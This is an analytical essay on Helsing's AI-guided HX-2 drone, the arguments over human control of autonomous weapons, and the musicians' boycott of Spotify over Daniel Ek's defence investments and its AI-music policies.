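But Helsing's own funding is awkward for the argument. Reuters' *Europe's Helsing raises $1.8 billion, valuing defence group at $18 billion* names mostly American investors in the 2026 round, along with a Canadian pension fund. Helsing says it is still predominantly European-owned, which is plausible because investors bought only a tenth of the company in that round. Still, Europe's best-funded defence startup raised its biggest round largely from North American investors. This supports Ek's complaint that Europe lacks capital for growing companies, and European ownership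 will get harder to keep if Helsing needs several more rounds of this size.

### The HX-2 strike drone

The HX-2 is an electric drone with X-shaped wings and four motors. It weighs 12 kg, flies at up to 220 km/h and has a stated range of up to 100 km. Helsing (2024) said that it was cheap to mass-produce and resistant to jamming, and that one operator could control a swarm.

DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes how a Ukrainian crew uses the HX-2. The crew normally flies it towards a target that a reconnaissance drone has found, though the HX-2 can also identify targets itself. The pilot confirms the target the AI has selected, and the drone completes the attack autonomously. It cannot yet tell whether a target has already been destroyed. The crew's commander also said that, like most drones, it was vulnerable to electronic warfare, which contradicts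 Helsing's claim of "full" resistance at launch.

Early results in Ukraine were poor, according to two leaked documents:

- A German defence ministry presentation from November 2025, which Bloomberg saw, said that only 25% of the HX-2s launched in front-line tests by one Ukrainian regiment. It also said that both the HX-2 and the HF-1, an earlier model that Helsing made with a Ukrainian company, lacked AI components needed for guidance and for finding targets, according to Kyiv Post.
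- A Ukrainian document sent to the ministry counted five hits in 14 cases, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. The causes were mostly unrelated to Russian air defences and included unstable video and awkward touch controls.

Both findings have limits. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the failed launches on the catapult, a serious fault but one unrelated to AI. If the guidance components really were missing, the tests are also weak evidence of how well the AI works. Fourteen cases are too few to give a precise hit rate, because five hits would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 15% to 60%, but they do rule out a rate close to 100%.

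Helsing rejected the reports. It said it did not know of the presentation, and a ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had not reviewed or approved it. In January 2026 the company said that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the HX-2 and that one had requested over 1,000 more after testing it. Chomsky reports in *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* that the company also cited hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Those trials took place far from Russian jamming, so they do not contradict the Ukrainian figures. Helsing later told DW that too few of the drones had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. That caution is fair, but it applies equally to the success the company claimed in January.

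When DW visited, the HX-2's motor failed to start on the first attempt, and the crew later abandoned the flight because cloud made navigation difficult. On its next mission, without the reporter, the crew hit a truck. A senior sergeant said the HF-1 had also begun badly but, after improvements, hit more than half its targets in the area. He wanted to keep using the HX-2.

In September 2026, Andersen reported on footage from the Ukrainian state outlet United24 that shows an HX-2 destroying a Russian rocket artillery system. She called it the first documented hit that could be verified. A soldier in the film says that the drone succeeds in most missions but needs a bigger warhead. The film shows that the HX-2 can work in combat, but not how often it does, because a state outlet chooses which attacks to show.

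On 25 February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved a first contract for Helsing, worth €269 million according to Page (2026), and one of the same size for its Berlin competitor Stark. The defence ministry had wanted a framework of more than €4 billion, but the committee capped spending at €1 billion per supplier and required its consent for further purchases. Helsing's first contract was for 4,300 HX-2s, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. That comes to about €63,000 each, including any equipment and support the contract covers. The small piloted drones Ukraine uses in huge numbers cost several hundred euros each, although they carry less and fly a fraction of the distance. To be worth buying, the HX-2 has to hit much more often than these drones or hit much more valuable targets.

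The HX-2 passed trials with live warheads in mid-November 2026. According to *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026), the German procurement office planned first deliveries and troop training before the end of the year. Firm orders still cover only the qualification phase (Großwald, *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification*, 2026).

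This history partly supports the idea that private money is faster. Helsing went from unveiling the drone to live-warhead trials with the German army in two years, while large arms programmes often take decades. But private money paid for only part of this, since the German government funded the drones for Ukraine. Helsing also announced the order for 6,000 HX-2s in early 2025, before the front-line tests that went badly. Investors can fund a weapon's development before any state orders it, but testing whether it works still takes just as long.

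### Human control

Helsing says that people make the decision to attack. Scherf promised "full human control and oversight" when the HX-2 came out. Antoine Bordes, the company's chief scientific officer, told students in June 2026 that AI should not make the decision to open fire, according to École Polytechnique's *The use of AI in the military* (2026).

Ek does not mention human control in any of the statements above. His closest remark, from 2021, was about ethical, transparent and responsible AI in general. The policy is therefore Helsing's. Ek shares responsibility for it as co-chairman, but nothing here supports attributing a more detailed view to him.

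It is not entirely clear how the policy applies to the HX-2. Calibre Defence describes a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* describes an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, and adds that the drone can complete missions without human input. DW's account fits the first description until the pilot confirms the target. After that, the drone operates autonomously, and the pilot can't call it back if jamming cuts the link.

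The main moral objection to going further comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which argued that people's obligations in using force cannot pass to machines and should determine the limits on autonomy (ICRC, 2018). In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so the HX-2 would become one if its pilot no longer had to confirm the target. Calibre Defence says that removing this step would be technically feasible and that Helsing keeps it for ethical reasons, so the company or its customers could later choose to drop it.

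Keeping a person in the loop may also achieve less than it seems to. Helsing acknowledges in *Dedication To Mission* that how well people scrutinise AI depends on their workload, their fatigue, the interface design and how reliable they think the AI is. An operator with a swarm, or with a stream of targets from hundreds of Clarity's agents, has less time to check each target than a pilot with one drone and one truck on the screen, and is more tempted to approve whatever appears. Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues in the institute's *What kinds of human involvement are necessary* that calls for "meaningful human control" are too vague about what the human is there to do.

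Defenders of more autonomy argue that war leaves no time for this. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* argues that an attack may arrive before anyone can decide, so people will increasingly set limits in advance and supervise. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European policy think tank cep, adds that a country which restrains itself alone puts itself at a military disadvantage without making war more humane. The argument about time is strongest for shooting down missiles and drones. It is much weaker for planned strikes like the one near Pokrovsk, where the crew waited hours for the order to launch against a truck dozens of kilometres away. The cep argument is a reason to seek verifiable international agreements, but until those exist, governments face a dilemma.

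Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the organisation behind them is public or private. Ek's complaints about European AI rules therefore do not apply to Helsing's weapons. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the exemption: national security is the responsibility of the member states, and international law is the better framework for rules on lethal force. It would no longer cover Clarity if, for example, a police force used the system to look for suspects. Armies that use Helsing's weapons must still obey the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, but those laws do not require Helsing to show a European regulator that its AI is safe.

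### Selling only to democracies

Helsing also says it works only with democracies. In 2021 it promised to focus on countries with "the highest democratic standards", according to Silicon Canals. It now says it has quantitative and qualitative guidelines for choosing customers, but does not set out the criteria in its ethics statement.

A strict rule based on published rankings could have excluded Ukraine, which the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classed as a "hybrid regime", between a democracy and an autocracy, even before the full-scale invasion. There is a good case for arming Ukraine anyway, but it depends partly on judgement about who is attacking whom. Judgement is harder for outsiders to check than a democracy score. Wired asked Helsing in 2023 whether it would sell to governments that had stripped judges of their independence and cracked down on LGBTQ rights, but got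 no answer, according to The Fader's *Spotify’s Daniel Ek secures €600 million investment in A.I military drone company* (2025). Bordes said in 2026 that Helsing trusts France, Germany, Britain and their allies, but reserves the right to choose among countries internally. The policy also can't guarantee that a customer stays democratic after buying the weapons.

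## Musicians' objections to weapons investment and AI-made music

Musicians began objecting to Ek's investment in Helsing in November 2021, the month he announced it, but few acted on it. The producer Darren Sangita said he would take his music off Spotify because he saw music as a tool for peace. The American percussionist Sameer Gupta cancelled his subscription and offered a 95% discount on his own recordings to anyone who did the same (Reilly, *Spotify CEO Daniel Ek criticised by artists for investing €100 million*). The artist b l u e s c r e e n called for a boycott over both the investment and low royalties (Ross, 2025, *Spotify CEO Daniel Ek becomes chairman of AI military start-up*). Dario Zenker, whose Munich label Ilian Tape left Spotify early, said he was surprised that nobody seemed to care (Garratt-Stanley, 2025, *Inside The Movement of Artists and Fans Boycotting Spotify*).

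### The boycott of 2025 and 2026

A much larger wave began in June 2025, when Prima Materia led a €600 million funding round for Helsing, which by then was making strike drones. The American indie band Deerhoof left Spotify first, writing "We don't want our music killing people." Xiu Xiu and King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard followed within weeks and Hotline TNT in August, according to Michigan Public's *Musicians keep leaving Spotify in protest of CEO's defense investments*. A few King Gizzard releases had to stay on Spotify because of existing licensing deals, Farrant reports in *'We don’t want our music killing people'*. Massive Attack, one of the best-known acts to join, announced its departure in September.

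In mid-November, a pro-Palestinian collective of more than 160 Basque musicians and bands launched its own boycott of Spotify, according to *Behind the Spotify boycott*, a fact-check by the European Broadcasting Union, the association of public broadcasters. The collective also complained about pay and how Spotify treats artists.

Some musicians have since returned to Spotify. The American duo Sylvan Esso left in September 2025 and came back a year later. Their singer, Amelia Meath, said they could not keep employing their team without Spotify, according to Stereogum's *Sylvan Esso Return To Spotify* (2026). She said their politics had not changed and asked fans not to listen to them on the platform. Other musicians are still leaving, though nobody keeps an official count. In November 2026, Demolder interviewed Paul Savage of Whozyerman, who was removing his entire catalogue, in *'Boycotts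 are always difficult'*.

Earlier boycotts of Spotify also ended with the artists returning. Taylor Swift left in 2014 over pay and came back three years later. Neil Young and Joni Mitchell left in 2022 over Covid misinformation on Joe Rogan's podcast, and returned in 2024 after other platforms began carrying the podcast too.

Ek answered his critics before most of the bands had left. In June 2025 he told the Financial Times, "I'm sure people will criticise it and that's OK," and said he was not concerned, according to the Northern Star, an American student newspaper. In the same interview he said he was "100 per cent convinced that this is the right thing for Europe", which doesn't address his critics' objections.

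### The argument for leaving

The musicians do not all give the same reasons, but most of their statements fit this argument:

1. Musicians' work earns Spotify its money.
2. Spotify made Ek rich.
3. Ek's wealth helps to fund AI weapons.
4. Making such weapons is wrong.
5. Musicians should therefore take their work off Spotify.

Spotify's main reply is that it and Helsing are "two totally separate companies", as an employee using the official Spotify for Artists account told Massive Attack's followers. That is correct, and it contradicts Xiu Xiu's claim that Spotify itself invests "music money" in drones. A related reply is that Ek invests his own fortune, not Spotify's money.

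But that wealth came largely from Spotify. By May 2025 Ek had sold more than $800 million of its shares, according to Negative White's *Spotify’s CEO Is Leading AI Warfare Investments*. The magazine concludes that subscribers are paying for the weapons, but the money from those sales came from other investors, who bought the shares. They paid as much as they did because they expected Spotify to keep earning money from music, so the link between subscribers and weapons is indirect. Even so, neither reply refutes the first three premises.

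The claim that the weapons are wrong is harder to settle. In *Why Massive Attack’s Case Against Spotify Doesn’t Hold Up*, an article for the Ukrainian state outlet United24, Kabachynskyi replies that Ukraine is defending its own territory and that Helsing's products save Ukrainian lives. He also accuses Massive Attack of hypocrisy because its music was still on the streaming service of Yandex, which pays taxes to the Russian state. That charge, even if fair, has no bearing on whether the weapons are justified.

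His main point is a strong argument against the view that Ukraine may defend itself but nobody should arm it. It will not persuade a pacifist such as Sangita. It also does not address the concerns of people who accept defensive weapons but worry about AI in particular, because an operator may fail to check each target properly even when the cause is just.

Some of the boycott's supporters overstate the legal case. *Why Artists Are Striking Spotify Over Daniel Ek’s AI-Offensive Weapons Bet*, a post on the artists' rights blog The Trichordist, claims that Helsing's weapons skirt "Article 36 of the Geneva Conventions". Article 36, which is in a 1977 protocol to the conventions, requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. It does not ban AI weapons, and the post gives no evidence that any state skipped the review.

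Even someone who accepts all four premises might not think that musicians must leave, because that depends on the purpose of leaving. Deerhoof did not want its success "tied to AI battle tech", which is a reason to go even if nothing else changes. Xiu Xiu also left, although Jamie Stewart of the band expected its exit to make no difference to Spotify. Joey DeFrancesco of United Musicians and Allied Workers, an American campaign group, wants to put pressure on the company, so he thinks artists should leave together. He compared a lone departure to one worker quitting a factory, which sends a message but changes little.

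Musicians who leave Spotify for another service may face the same problem, because Amazon and Google also run music services and sell technology to the American military. Seth Hubbard, who runs Xiu Xiu's label, asked where one draws the line. The singer Kadhja Bonet went further than most and decided to keep her future releases off Apple, Deezer, Amazon and YouTube as well as Spotify.

### False claims about Israel

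The EBU found no evidence that Israel was using Helsing's weapons in Gaza, though many people came to believe this. It traced the confusion partly to Massive Attack, which announced its departure from Spotify alongside its support for No Music for Genocide, a campaign to withdraw music from the Israeli market. The band said the two causes were separate. Xiu Xiu hinted at an Israeli connection without offering evidence. In Spain, activists threw red paint at an FC Barcelona shop because Spotify sponsors the club.

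Helsing said in September 2025 that its technology was deployed only in European countries, for deterrence and for Ukraine's defence. Some posts pointed instead to Saab, a Helsing investor with suppliers in Israel, but Saab's suppliers do not show where Helsing's products go. The fact-check relies partly on Helsing's word, so it cannot rule out use elsewhere, but the people making the claim have produced nothing to support it.

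The correction removes only the charge that a Spotify subscription helps to arm Israel. The pacifist objection, the objection to AI weapons and the complaints about pay do not depend on who Helsing's customers are.

### What a departure costs Spotify

Spotify pays royalties pro rata, so an artist with 1% of all streams earns 1% of the royalties. Suppose subscribers pay €150 million in a month and Spotify passes on €100 million, which is close to the real proportion. An artist with 1% of streams earns €1 million. If that artist leaves and no subscriber cancels, Spotify still keeps €50 million. The remaining artists share the full €100 million instead of €99 million, so they earn about 1% more on average.

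Spotify loses money only if listeners leave too. If 1% of subscribers cancel, its revenue falls by €1.5 million. Spotify's part falls by €0.5 million, and the royalty pool drops to €99 million, the same amount the remaining acts shared before the others left. Nick Sanborn, the other half of Sylvan Esso, said in MusicRadar's *It feels like the most ‘us’ thing we’ve ever done* that the duo wanted listeners to switch services and were not trying to get other artists to leave.

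Each of these bands probably accounts for far less than 1% of Spotify's streams. Kabachynskyi puts Massive Attack's total at around 1.8 billion. Spotify paid out $10 billion in 2024, and Garratt-Stanley puts the average payment at $0.003 to $0.005 a stream, which implies two to three trillion streams that year. Massive Attack's all-time total is less than 0.1% of that.

Spotify kept growing during the boycott. The 2025 figures come from PPC Land's *Spotify surpasses 700 million users with €582M operating income in Q3*, and the 2026 figures come from Houghton's *Spotify Q3 2026* (2026). The percentages are changes from the year before.

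| Third quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 713 million (+11%) | 788 million (+11%) |
| Paying subscribers | 281 million (+12%) | 306 million (+9%) |
| Revenue | €4.3 billion (+7%) | €5.0 billion (+16%) |

Without exchange-rate changes, revenue would have grown by 12% in 2025. Subscriber growth slowed the following year, and the boycott, higher prices or both may have contributed. Subscription revenue rose 17% in the year to 2026, much faster than the number of subscribers, so the average subscriber was paying more. If the boycott had any effect, it was too small to see in these totals.

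Leaving Spotify affects some musicians much more than others. Will Anderson of Hotline TNT sold over 300 albums during a 24-hour livestream, which he said earned more than the band usually made from months of Spotify streams. Selling directly works for a band with devoted fans, but it does less to reach new ones. Young (2026) points out in *The Spotify Paradox* that an artist who leaves also gives up playlists, recommendations and data about listeners. Ek and Zuckerberg's essay presented AI-driven discovery as a benefit to artists, but that discovery also makes Spotify harder to leave.

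Ek announced that he would step down as chief executive less than two weeks after Massive Attack left Spotify. The company said his decision had nothing to do with the controversy. Ek said he wanted more time for European companies working on big problems, according to Reuters' *Spotify founder Daniel Ek shifts focus to defence and health tech* (2025). Simon Dyson, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought the protests were "starting to become a distraction", but his comment doesn't show that they caused Ek's decision. The change did not resolve the boycotters' objection, since Ek stayed on as executive chairman and gained more time for investments like Helsing.

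### Ek on AI-made music

Spotify also drew anger over AI-made music. In the summer of 2025, an AI-generated band called Velvet Sundown collected millions of streams there under a "verified artist" badge.

Ek told the BBC in September 2023 that Spotify would not ban AI-made music altogether. He accepted tools that help musicians, such as the pitch-correction software Auto-Tune, but not the use of AI to imitate artists without their consent. He saw AI music that is clearly influenced by existing artists but doesn't impersonate them as a contested middle ground, and he expected the argument about it to last for many years.

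In May 2024 Ek angered musicians by writing on X that the cost of creating "content" was now "close to zero". The Music (2024) collected the replies. The Future of Music Coalition, an American advocacy group, pointed out that records can still be expensive to make, especially for musicians who pay their collaborators fairly. Clayton Blaha, co-founder of the producer Skrillex's record label, predicted that Spotify would use free AI content to finish off artists financially.

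Four days after the post, Ek said he had been "far too vague" and had used a "clumsy definition of content". He said he had meant that microphones, laptops and cameras had become much cheaper, and was asking how great work could stand out among everything people now produce. The question is reasonable, but his first post ignored the cost of musicians' time, which remains even when equipment is cheaper. His original phrase fits AI-generated songs better, because a user can make one in minutes with almost no work.

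Pro-rata payout gives musicians a reason to object to such songs even if they don't copy anyone. If AI tracks make up 1% of streams and bring in no new subscribers, everyone else shares €99 million instead of €100 million in the example above.

### Spotify's rules on AI

In September 2025, while Ek was still chief executive, Spotify announced three measures:

- **Impersonation:** Spotify allows an imitation of an artist's voice only if the artist has authorised it.
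- **Spam:** A filter looks for tactics such as mass uploads, duplicates and very short tracks, and Spotify stops recommending what it catches.
- **Disclosure:** Artists can state in a song's credits how they used AI, for example for the vocals or the instruments.

The impersonation rule matches the distinction Ek made in 2023. The rules still allow AI songs that borrow an artist's style, which he had called a middle ground. The disclosure rule is the weakest because it is voluntary, and people who want to pass off AI music as their own have little reason to disclose it.

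In the summer of 2026 Spotify went further, announcing "AI Persona" badges for AI-generated artists and saying it would keep their music out of recommended playlists. By October it had labelled thousands of profiles, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges* (2026). McNeal (2026) reports in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* that Spotify also planned to give all artists its Artist Profile Protection tool by the end of the year.

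In December 2025, less than three months after Spotify's impersonation rule came out, Futurism reported that AI copies of songs by King Gizzard, one of the boycotting bands, had appeared on Spotify under the name "King Lizard Wizard". Spotify removed them and said it had paid no royalties on them. The rule gave Spotify grounds to remove the copies, but its systems had not stopped them from going up, and the real band was no longer on the service to compete with them.

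Spotify's own numbers give little indication of how well the rules work. In October 2026 it reported excluding more than 50 million spam and "slop" tracks from recommendations that year, and removing more than 75 million. Some headlines confused the two. River (2026) describes the smaller group as removed in *Spotify Removes Over 50 Million AI 'Slop and Spam' Tracks*, but EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) notes that those tracks may still be on the service.

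EconoTimes also notes that Spotify gave no period for the 75 million tracks. Spotify had already published the same figure in September 2025, for the twelve months before the new rules, so it cannot be a result of them. The tracks were not necessarily all made with AI, since people can upload duplicates and very short tracks without it. To judge the filter, one would need to know how much spam it misses and how many honest musicians it catches by mistake. Spotify says that AI detection "has limitations" and will get harder.

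### The remix tool

Spotify is also developing a tool that will let fans make AI covers and remixes of existing songs for an extra charge on top of their subscription. Universal Music, the largest record company, has agreed to take part. According to Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Believe klinkt sich bei KI-Remixen von Spotify ein*, so have the publisher Kobalt, the distributor Believe and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels. The Financial Times reported that Spotify was aiming for an early 2027 launch and considering a price of $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026).

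Ek had stepped down as chief executive before these deals, so his earlier remarks were not about the tool. The closest statement from one of his successors came in October 2025, when Spotify announced that it would develop AI products with the record companies. Alex Norström, then co-president, said that technology should serve artists and not the other way around. Believe's agreement partly reflects this, because its artists choose whether to take part and earn royalties if they do, according to Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026).

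Kołodziej (2026), in *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion*, asks whether Spotify is policing one kind of AI music while making money from another. Consent does distinguish the two, and Ek insisted on that distinction in 2023. But one artist's consent does not protect other musicians from competition. If AI remixes count as ordinary streams, they will take royalties from artists who refused to take part. Spotify could avoid that by paying for remixes only out of the extra subscription charge.
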